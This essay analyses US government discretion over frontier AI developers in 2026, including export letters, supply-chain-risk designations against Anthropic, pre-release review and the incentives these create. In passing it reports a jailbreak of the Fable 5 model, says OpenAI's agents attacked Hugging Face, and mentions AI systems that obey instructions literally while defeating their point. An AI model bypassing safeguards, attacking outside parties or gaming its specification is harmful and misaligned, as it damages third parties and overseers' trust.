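# Government discretion over frontier AI developers: dependence, political favour and concentrated power

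## Which government decisions an AI developer depends on

Government discretion over frontier AI developers is the freedom of officials to grant, refuse, delay or withdraw things these companies need. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models that are among the most capable of their day. They need government approval for much of their business, including exporting controlled technology, employing foreign researchers, selling to public agencies and connecting data centres to the grid. The federal government makes most of these decisions for American developers, and the law gives officials wide discretion in many of them.

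In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The company had refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two strongest models from all foreign nationals. The company could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. The order lasted eighteen days. Whatever the merits of either decision, every other developer could see how it affected Anthropic.

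### Bound and discretionary decisions

A clerk at a licensing office renews a driving licence after receiving the form, the fee and proof of a passed eye test. The criteria are published, so the clerk does not need to form an opinion of the driver, and an applicant who is wrongly turned away can point to the rule. A police officer who stops the same driver for going slightly over the speed limit may lawfully write a ticket or give a warning. The officer's decision is discretionary, meaning that published criteria do not settle it in advance. This gives drivers a reason to seek the officer's favour that they do not have with the clerk.

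Most government decisions about AI developers involve both fixed rules and official judgement. For example, a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the Bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control arm, approves an application if the applicant accepts the licence conditions and there is "no unacceptable risk" of diversion to unauthorised uses or users. The criterion is published, but officials still have to judge which risks are acceptable.

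Officials may also have discretion over whether the conditions for using a power are met. Many statutes let an official act only after establishing some fact, for instance that a supplier endangers government systems. This required finding is the legal predicate of the power. A precisely defined predicate constrains the official almost as much as a checklist would. The constraint is much weaker if the predicate is vague, or if judges are reluctant to second-guess the finding because it concerns national security. Officials can also exercise discretion through delay. Leaving an application unanswered for months can harm a company as much as refusing it, and the official may never have to give a reason.

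The worry is that dependence on these decisions changes how companies behave. Developer capture occurs when a developer shapes its conduct to please officials because they can hurt or favour it at will. It needs no order, and often no threat. A developer might drop a public criticism, soften a usage policy or hire a well-connected lobbyist based purely on its own guess about what will please officials. When officials do pressure a company through threats or hints, without a formal order, American lawyers call it jawboning.

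Regulatory capture, the older and better-known idea, is the reverse relation, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Both relations can hold at once. Suppose a developer lifts a restriction that officials dislike, and the officials then let its engineers draft the test that every rival's next model must pass. The company has given way on its policy and the agency on its standards, and each has a motive to keep the exchange going. Good relations between a developer and an agency therefore don't show which of them is making concessions.

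### Markets, talent and services

A frontier developer depends on government decisions for three things: customers, staff, and the inputs and technical help it needs to operate.

**Markets.** The Bureau of Industry and Security decides who needs an export licence and who gets one. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 3,000 items on the Bureau's control list. The Bureau also restricts sales to listed buyers and for listed purposes. "Export" includes posting non-public data on the internet, but the controls generally don't cover software that anyone may download and pass on. For a long time, they also didn't cover selling access to a model that stayed on the company's own servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau said that remote use of cloud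 software is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. The letter of June 2026 departed from that view.

AI developers can sell to government agencies, whose contracting officers award contracts using standard clauses from a government-wide regulation. The president can direct agencies to add conditions. Courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between such a condition and economical, efficient purchasing, a test that the Institute for Law & AI regards as lenient. Some discretion is unavoidable, since any buyer may prefer one product to another. Excluding a supplier through a formal finding of risk is a stronger measure, because it can also bind the government's other contractors.

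Model releases became subject to government decisions only in mid-2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary pre-release review of the strongest models but did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, under export law, Anthropic had to withdraw two models already on sale.

Frontier developers recruit worldwide. To bring in a foreign researcher, the employer usually petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security. If the recruit is abroad, a State Department consular officer then decides on the visa. The company may also need an export licence. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. It requires a licence if sending the same material to that country would require one. Green-card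 holders and certain protected groups, such as refugees, are exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a separate licence application for each foreign employee, with a passport, a full career history that explains any gaps, and a plan for keeping the technology from everyone else. A licence lapses if the employee's visa or work permission lapses, so a problem at one department can void another's approval. Developers could ignore these rules for most of their staff as long as their models were not controlled technology. The June order to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees.

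**Services.** A developer buys some services from private firms under official supervision and gets others directly from the government.

- Chips and computing: a developer that fills a data centre in Texas needs no export licence for its chips, but Commerce decides whether advanced chips may go to a number of foreign countries, and with them the computing capacity that developers could rent there. At home, the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first in the queue and even allocate scarce goods. The Institute for Law & AI note that nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also depends on periodic renewal by Congress, and the term they describe ran to September 2025.
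- Grid connections: the local utility connects the data centre, state commissions supervise its terms, and federal regulators oversee the interstate transmission network. State commissioners do not answer to the White House, so in this one area a developer's dependence is spread over many hands.
- Government testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, examines models by agreement with their makers. Developers value such tests partly because government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattack that outsiders may not. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company recalls working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before it launched one of the two models, Fable 5, to look for ways around its safeguards. The order came all the same.

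These decisions vary considerably in how much discretion officials have and how quickly they can use it. A grid connection takes years and involves hearings. But a handful of senior officials can set in motion the three instruments at the centre of the events of 2026 quickly and largely out of public view.

### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs an export licence, without publishing a rule. One legal basis for these letters is a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Under the text in force in 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security may notify a company individually that specific exports require a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up serving military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country. If the company applies, the Bureau starts from a presumption of denial.

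A letter appeals to officials because it can take effect on the day it arrives, whereas an agency must ordinarily publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments before the rule binds anyone. The chip designer Nvidia received a letter on 26 August 2022 that required a licence for sales of certain chips to China and Russia, and six weeks later the Bureau issued a general rule on AI chips. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce sends such letters to chip companies fairly regularly, does not publish them, and often turns them into public restrictions afterwards.

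In a letter of 12 June 2026, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department extended this instrument from chips to the use of a model. The public learned of the letter from Anthropic, which said that it had received it at 5:21 that afternoon and that it gave no specifics about the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official then confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. Rival developers would have had little information about how to avoid a similar one.

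### Supply-chain-risk designations

A supply-chain-risk designation is a US finding that a supplier endangers government systems. It lets agencies exclude the supplier and bar contractors from using its products in covered work. Congress has passed two statutes authorizing these designations. The first, from 2011, applies only to the Defense Department and covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), applies across federal procurement and covers what "any person" might do to a product.

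Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, his FASCSA determination included the legally required findings that Claude's continued presence in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, that removing it was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found an urgent security interest in acting at once. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Each finding was a judgment by the head of a department that had just failed to get the contract terms it wanted.

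The choice of statute also determines which court hears a company's challenge. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress sends challenges under FASCSA directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, whereas Anthropic could challenge the other designation in a trial court in California. The two courts reached opposite results. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors must still comply with the FASCSA designation, while a permanent injunction blocks the other. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling for the Pentagon covers Defense Department work and does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government.

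### Pre-release review

Pre-release review is government examination of a model before the public may use it. In the United States, it rests on the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to consult several other offices and, within 60 days, create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director uses the classified process to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

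A developer can formally decline, but the practical consequences are hard to judge for a company that also needs licences, visas and contracts from the same administration. The secrecy of the terms makes them harder to judge. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House completed the framework on time, at the start of August. The leading developers had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. More than a month later the text was still confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither side has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. This arrangement is closer to the discretion of the roadside officer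 described above than to the role of the clerk.

Unlike these three instruments, the White House accord of 29 September gives officials no new power. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the heads of six companies promised internal controls on their strongest models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding. Any pressure to keep the promises has to come from outside the accord, for example from public opinion or from the licences and contracts that the same government grants.

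### Chronology

Reports differ slightly on the date of the March designations. Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March, but Anthropic's court filing dates the notices to 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Hegseth and Trump had already announced their intention on social media on 27 February. The source for the start of the contract is weak, a brief news item from Press Rundown titled *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, an online log of policy changes, records the end of the export order in *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

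The litigation continued into the autumn. Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In December, CNA (2026) reported the White House's first deadlines under the accord.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon | Press Rundown |
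| 3–4 March 2026 | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes | National Law Review; The Vanguard USA |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the executive order that sets up voluntary pre-release review | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce sends its export order; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mayer Brown |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce ends the export order | Digital Policy Alert |
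| Early August 2026 | The White House completes the review framework and does not publish it | CBS News |
| 27 August 2026 | The California court sets aside the designation under the 2011 statute | National Law Review |
| 25 September 2026 | The Washington appeals court upholds the FASCSA designation, 2–1 | Associated Press |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Infosecurity Magazine |
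| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the appeals court for a rehearing | The Vanguard USA |
| 18 November 2026 | The government opposes the rehearing | Foretek |
| 3 December 2026 | Accord milestones set: external auditors by 31 December, board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 | CNA |

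## The case for leaving the decision to the executive

Trump administration officials defend case-by-case control of AI developers on grounds of national security and democratic authority. Anthropic says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter contained no specifics. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI czar, gave a fuller explanation, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG", reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer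 model over safety". He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes a broader case. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he handles the government's relations with developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an October interview in which he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption as precedent, and said the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

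Supporters of leaving the decision to the executive argue that dangerous capabilities appear faster than legislatures act, that the evidence is often secret, that thresholds fixed in advance go out of date, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military use by an elected government. Any of these arguments might justify a power to act fast, a power to act without giving reasons, or both. These powers are separate, and many officials have only the first. A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it that afternoon, but has to leave a notice naming the violation, and the owner can contest it the following week.

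### Speed

If a tester finds a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people already use, no legislature can respond in an afternoon. Michael told his interviewers that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back the jailbroken model, and that people could count on the president to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

History gives this argument some support. According to the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), regulation of a technology almost always arrives well after the harm. Mark Twain described the damage from gold mining in California in 1872, and hydraulic mining there continued until 1884. The stock market crashed in 1929, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dates from 1934. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight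 of coal dust began only in 1969.

These delays show that new laws come late, but they don't justify letting officials act without legal authority. A court stopped the hydraulic miners, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against fraud because Congress had given it that power. Congress can pass a law in advance that lets officials act within hours when they need to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on in June, is a law of this kind. The disagreement is therefore over how precisely Congress should define an emergency power over AI models, and what an official should have to show after using it.

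The administration also contributes to the delay. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably reach that number after the November elections. He sees the president's veto as a greater obstacle, since Congress can override it only with 67 senators and 290 representatives. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and his opposition is a large part of what slows Congress, so it is awkward for his officials to cite that slowness as a reason for executive control.

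The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that New York's law takes effect a year later. Neither law would have stopped a jailbreak, but they weaken the claim that technology moves too fast for any statute to be useful.

An official with two hours to act cannot write a full legal opinion, so the need for speed justifies a short first letter. It is a poor reason for staying silent afterwards, and becomes a weaker one each day the order stays in force. When Rozenshtein was writing, three days after the June letter, the government had still not published its legal basis. Commerce's earlier treatment of Nvidia shows that a public rule can soon follow a fast order.

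Michael's October remarks stretch the argument beyond emergencies. His example was an emergency, a jailbroken model that its maker would not withdraw, but his interviewers had asked about keeping companies in line, after a White House official had named export controls as a possible means of pressure. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarises his position as a vow to use such tools on companies that don't cooperate with the government. The need for speed justifies acting against a dangerous model before anyone can hold a hearing, but it doesn't support using the same power against an uncooperative company whose models pose no urgent danger.

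### Secret evidence

The June executive order classifies the way the government measures a model's cyber capabilities, and there are sensible reasons for doing so. Publishing a description of a working jailbreak would teach attackers how to use it. A detailed account of how the National Security Agency tests a model might reveal which software weaknesses the agency already knows about. Michael himself told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch such weaknesses.

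This is a reason to keep some evidence from the public. It applies much less to the developer, which needs the details of a flaw to repair it, and hardly at all to a judge or a congressional committee cleared to read classified material. American judges regularly examine secret evidence in private. An agency can also publish its general reason for a decision while withholding the technical detail, for example by saying that testers got past a model's safeguards and obtained working attack code.

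Sacks did something close to this in June, when he publicly described what kind of flaw the partner had found, why he considered it serious, what officials had asked for and how the company had responded. If a former official could safely say that much within days, Commerce could probably have said it too. The harder question was how serious the flaw was, and the two sides flatly disagreed about it. Rozenshtein reports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. The company said that the government had known of these vulnerabilities before Fable 5's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

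An outsider cannot resolve that disagreement from two competing summaries, but a technically competent reviewer with a security clearance might. Secrecy therefore makes independent review more valuable, because the public has no other way to check an official's judgment. Secret evidence can also slow a decision if several agencies must first agree on who may see it, so the need for secrecy is a weak argument for giving the executive the power to act fast.

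### Thresholds

Suppose a law requires government approval for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer could avoid the requirement by training just below the threshold. It could also find a more efficient method and reach the same dangerous capability with half the computing power, so the law would not cover the model even though no one intended to evade it. The law might also cover a large but harmless model that predicts the weather.

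When rules fail their purpose in this way, legal scholars call it the governance misspecification problem. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, an Institute for Law & AI page, describes the problem and gives compute thresholds as one example. The scholars borrow the idea from AI safety research, where a system may follow its instructions to the letter and still defeat their point. They draw on historical cases of rules that went wrong, and they propose designing legal rules better.

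The argument is strong against a single fixed numerical threshold. It supports giving officials the flexibility to assess what a particular model can do and to respond quickly to a capability that nobody had listed, without waiting for someone to amend a rule. But officials who judge each model individually can still explain each judgment. The explanation matters more when there is no threshold, because developers then have no other way to learn what the government considers dangerous.

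The best reason for keeping the test confidential is that a secret threshold is harder to game than a published one. But a company that asks officials about several of its models, as the June framework allows, will learn roughly where the threshold is. If thresholds are removed altogether, developers can't adjust their models to a known standard, but they can still try to win favour with the officials who decide.

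The other drawback of executive discretion is inconsistency. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. There may have been a good reason for treating them differently, but under a published criterion officials would have had to give it.

### The supplier's veto

Michael's argument about military use differs from the other three because it rests on who should decide. It would hold even if AI advanced slowly and all the evidence were public. Voters choose a government, the government commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the limits on what those forces may do. If a private company answerable to its shareholders can forbid a lawful use through its terms of service, it can place a further limit on national defence that voters cannot remove.

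He made the practical case to CNBC in November, in an interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part. Anthropic was a risk, he said, because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and pointed out that weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain. If those developers could not use the product for their work, he said, "then they're a risk to our supply chain". In an earlier post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, he stressed that the designation also covered the "Defense Industrial Base", the private companies that supply the military.

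The argument strongly supports the government's freedom to buy from someone else. A military that builds its planning around one model has reason to worry if the maker can withdraw it or refuse a use in the middle of a war. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after contract talks had collapsed. This shows how dependent the military had become, and also that Anthropic's restrictions allowed a good deal of military work.

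Accounts differ on how far the restrictions reached. CNBC reported that Anthropic had insisted on two limits, against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while Michael described much broader restrictions. If Michael is right, a missile manufacturer could hardly use Claude at all, and there is a serious case for keeping it out of the manufacturer's covered work. Under the two limits CNBC reported, most of the manufacturer's engineers could have kept using it.

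OpenAI's contracts pose a further difficulty. The company said in July that its Defense Department work does not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Two of these limits appear to be much the same as Anthropic's, yet the department has kept OpenAI as a supplier. Michael could answer that the contracts differ in who interprets the limits, or in what happens when the two sides disagree. OpenAI's statement partly supports this, since it says a company's role is to help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". But his objection would then be to the terms of a particular contract rather than to the existence of a restriction, and the department would need to say which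 terms made the difference.

The case for executive discretion doesn't depend on a need for speed or secrecy. The dispute had been running since the winter, the department gave its own offices months to remove Anthropic's products, and Michael explained his reasons on television. An elected government's authority over its armed forces supports a power to set contract terms and choose suppliers who accept them. Officials can exercise that power through ordinary purchasing and give their reasons. Calling a supplier a security risk goes further, because it affects other companies' purchasing decisions, and a supplier's veto alone doesn't show that the supplier is dangerous in the way the designation implies.

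### Existing laws in place of new ones

At a conference in Napa, California, on 4 November, Michael said that "in the next week or two" the task force would set out all the federal laws and regulations that apply to domestic AI developers, to give Americans confidence that the companies would "do the right thing". He warned that the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

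The worry that Congress will act badly is in tension with the argument from speed, which was that Congress could not keep up. The worry about bad legislation is reasonable after an election in which AI influenced many voters. Michael also distrusts developers who ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals do not get there first. People with quite different politics suspect, too, that large developers want rules that suit them. The conservative site Townhall, in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), argues that new federal rules could entrench the dominant companies and crush open-source competitors.

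The list does not appear to have come out by 4 December, a month after the promise. The White House's statement on a task-force meeting on 3 December dealt with the voluntary accord, and CNA's report of it mentions no list of laws. The closest thing to a plan is a Justice Department memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced the day after Michael's speech. It set up a separate task force to organise civil and criminal enforcement and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving advanced AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. That could make enforcement more consistent, and it also gives a small group in Washington early notice of every such case it asks about.

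A fair amount of existing law already applies to AI developers. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. He thinks the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting, Townhall reports. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, writes that developers are also bound by product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law, and that state attorneys general can bring cases too. But she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

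The laws Khan describes mostly work through the courts after someone has suffered harm, and a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove the case in public. Export controls can apply before any harm occurs and can start with a private letter. A developer would learn very little about its actual exposure from a list of both kinds. Export law was already in force in June 2026, and Commerce's advisory opinions on cloud software would have led a careful lawyer to expect no such order. Rozenshtein points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it. To be useful, the promised list would have to include how each agency now interprets its powers and when it expects to use them. That would be a published criterion, and it would narrow the discretion Michael defends elsewhere.

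### The answer to favouritism

Critics suspect that the administration singled out Anthropic because it dislikes the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that suspicion when he celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to have "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". In August a federal judge found that one of the two supply-chain designations rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. That inquiry concerns chips rather than models, and its existence does not show that the holdings influenced him.

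The administration's best reply is that it treated Anthropic differently because Anthropic behaved differently. According to Sacks, the warning came from a partner that both sides trusted. If that partner was Amazon, it was a large investor in Anthropic and its supplier of computing power, so it had strong financial reasons to want Fable 5 on sale. Officials asked for a repair before issuing an order. They lifted the order within three weeks, which suggests they were not trying to ruin the company. An appeals court later upheld the other supply-chain designation, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic's executives still meet the White House task force alongside their rivals.

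This reply is plausible, and a security flaw can be real even when an official is hostile to the developer. But the reply depends on a comparison that outsiders cannot make. If GPT-5.5 could expose the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic said, outsiders would need to know whether officials tested it in the same way, whether they asked OpenAI for a repair and what OpenAI did. A record showing that officials made the same requests of both companies, and that the companies responded differently, would be strong evidence that the administration acted fairly. Officials who act without giving reasons leave themselves without that record, even when they have acted fairly.

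## The case that discretion makes developers compliant

Without that record, other developers had to guess why Anthropic lost its two strongest models in June. They needed better safeguards if the jailbreak was the whole reason, but they also needed to avoid quarrels with the government if Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part. A cautious company would do both. Critics of executive discretion argue that this reluctance to quarrel with the government can spread through the industry even when officials act in good faith.

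Proponents of this view argue that an official can impose a large loss on a developer by stopping it from selling its best model. The official need not publish reasons, so the developer can't be sure which of its actions would prompt such a decision. A court may overturn the decision, but perhaps only after customers have left. Even if the developer wins in court, it will need the same officials for its next licence or release. Its rivals are also watching, and they can adjust their own conduct without any official having spoken to them.

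### What a concession is worth

Suppose officials want a developer to drop a restriction on military use. Dropping it would cost the developer C, for example because some customers and researchers would leave. Officials would impose a loss L on the developer with probability p1 if it refuses and with a smaller probability p0 if it concedes. A court would restore a share r of the loss.

On average, refusing costs the developer p1 × (1 − r) × L. Conceding costs C plus p0 × (1 − r) × L. The developer comes out ahead by conceding when:

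C < (p1 − p0) × (1 − r) × L

In an example with invented numbers, officials can impose a $1 billion loss on a developer, and no court would restore any of it. The probability that they impose it is 25% if the developer refuses and 5% if it concedes. Conceding therefore reduces the expected loss from $250 million to $50 million, so the developer would accept a concession costing it up to $200 million, even though no official has issued an order. The cases below keep the $1 billion loss and vary the other assumptions.

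| Illustrative case | p1 | p0 | r | Largest concession worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No court remedy, no clear criteria | 25% | 5% | 0 | $200 million |
| A court restores half the loss | 25% | 5% | 50% | $100 million |
| A court restores nine-tenths of it | 25% | 5% | 90% | $20 million |
| Clear criteria make refusal less risky | 10% | 5% | 0 | $50 million |
| Clear criteria, and a court restores half | 10% | 5% | 50% | $25 million |
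| Conceding brings no protection | 25% | 25% | 0 | $0 |

The share r depends on the chance of winning and on how much of the loss a victory would recover. If a developer has even odds in court and winning would recover 60% of the loss, r is 30% and the developer would concede up to $140 million. The amount recovered depends heavily on timing. A judge who suspends an order in its first week can prevent most of the loss, but one who annuls it two years later can't bring back customers who have signed with a rival. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, estimates that the sanctions on Anthropic would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not issued a preliminary injunction.

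Clear criteria would narrow the gap between p1 and p0. If a statute listed the only grounds for blocking a model, officials would find it harder to block one in retaliation for its developer's criticism, so p1 for that kind of refusal would fall towards p0. Some gap would remain, because officials would still judge whether the facts met the criteria. The developer would still have a strong incentive to fix any flaw on the list, as the statute intends.

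The last row of the table shows an official so hostile that conceding brings no relief. Companies concede nothing to such an official, so officials who want concessions must appear willing to spare the companies that comply.

Punishing one company can also change what the others expect. Suppose four rivals each put p1 at 10%, so each would concede up to $50 million. After watching officials punish a fifth company, they raise their estimates to 25%, and each would now concede up to $200 million. That one punishment has raised the most the four would concede in total from $200 million to $800 million.

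The parties will also deal with each other again. If officials made five demands that each cost the developer $180 million, each would fall below the $200 million ceiling. A developer that judged each demand on its own would concede $900 million in total, nearly as much as the loss it feared. One that looked further ahead might refuse the first demand to discourage the rest, but it would then have to take its next application to officials it had just defied. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that restrictions like those of June could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

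The formula assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, but the developer has to guess them, and a company that is about to sell shares may fear an uncertain loss more than the average suggests. The formula also fits almost any behaviour. Anthropic's refusal in February could mean that it valued its two limits very highly, or that it underestimated what officials would do. The formula makes the argument precise enough to examine, but it doesn't prove that developer capture is happening.

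### Investments that cannot be moved

Before a mining company digs, it can take its money to another country, so the host government has reason to offer good terms. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, and the government can ask for more. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Raymond Vernon described the version between multinational companies and host countries in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, and called it the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the first bargain favours the company, but power shifts to the government as the company's assets become hostages.

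An AI developer can hardly move its data centre out of Texas. Its models are only files, but sending them to a new headquarters abroad would be an export, and officials could require a licence for it. A power over releases gives officials especially strong leverage just before a launch, when the developer has already paid to train the model but hasn't yet earned anything from the public.

Models also go out of date within months, so a developer has to keep investing. A government that treats a developer badly this year may get a weaker model next year, which gives the developer leverage that a mine owner lacks. Foreign investors have gained another protection since Vernon wrote. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that international investment agreements now stop governments from easily renegotiating natural resource contracts. An American developer facing its own government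 cannot invoke such a treaty and must rely on Congress and American courts.

### Promises that officials can break

A government's promise to use its powers only against dangerous models would reassure nobody if the same officials could drop it when it became inconvenient. A government makes a commitment credible by making it difficult or damaging to itself to break. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways to do this. A ruler can build a reputation for keeping promises, or can accept rules that leave no room for breaking them. They argue that rulers have very seldom managed the first, because financial pressure eventually led them to break agreements.

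Their main example is borrowing by the English Crown. The Stuart kings were constantly short of money, which gave them a reason to repay one loan so that they could get the next, yet they obtained most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. It did not repay a 1617 loan until 1628. The courts gave lenders limited protection because the king could dismiss judges, as James I did with Chief Justice Coke and Charles I with Chief Justice Crew.

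After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer remove judges at will. It could still act in a crisis, but not alone. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. Some historians doubt that 1688 changed so much, since interest rates did not fall straight away and property had long been fairly secure. Even if they are right, the Stuarts before the revolution needed lenders and still broke their agreements with them.

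The June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but developers could not rely on that because officials could still use export law, as they did ten days later. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, had warned founders in 2025 that innovation depends on trust that contracts and rules will hold. He repeated the warning in Techdirt's *AI Bros Wanted Trump* (2026), three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their break with Anthropic.

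### Pressure without an order

In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban books or prosecute booksellers, but it sent wholesalers lists of titles it found objectionable, asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Max Silverstein & Sons, the exclusive wholesaler for four New York paperback publishers in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm refused new orders for the listed titles and had its staff collect unsold copies from shops. The lists included the novel *Peyton Place* and several publications that the state later admitted were not legally obscene.

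In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court found the scheme unconstitutional. It accepted that Silverstein was formally free to ignore the notices, but observed that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute. Its criticisms of the procedure closely match the terms of the formula. The commission's mandate was so vague that a distributor had to guess what the commission objected to, and there was no hearing beforehand and no court review afterwards.

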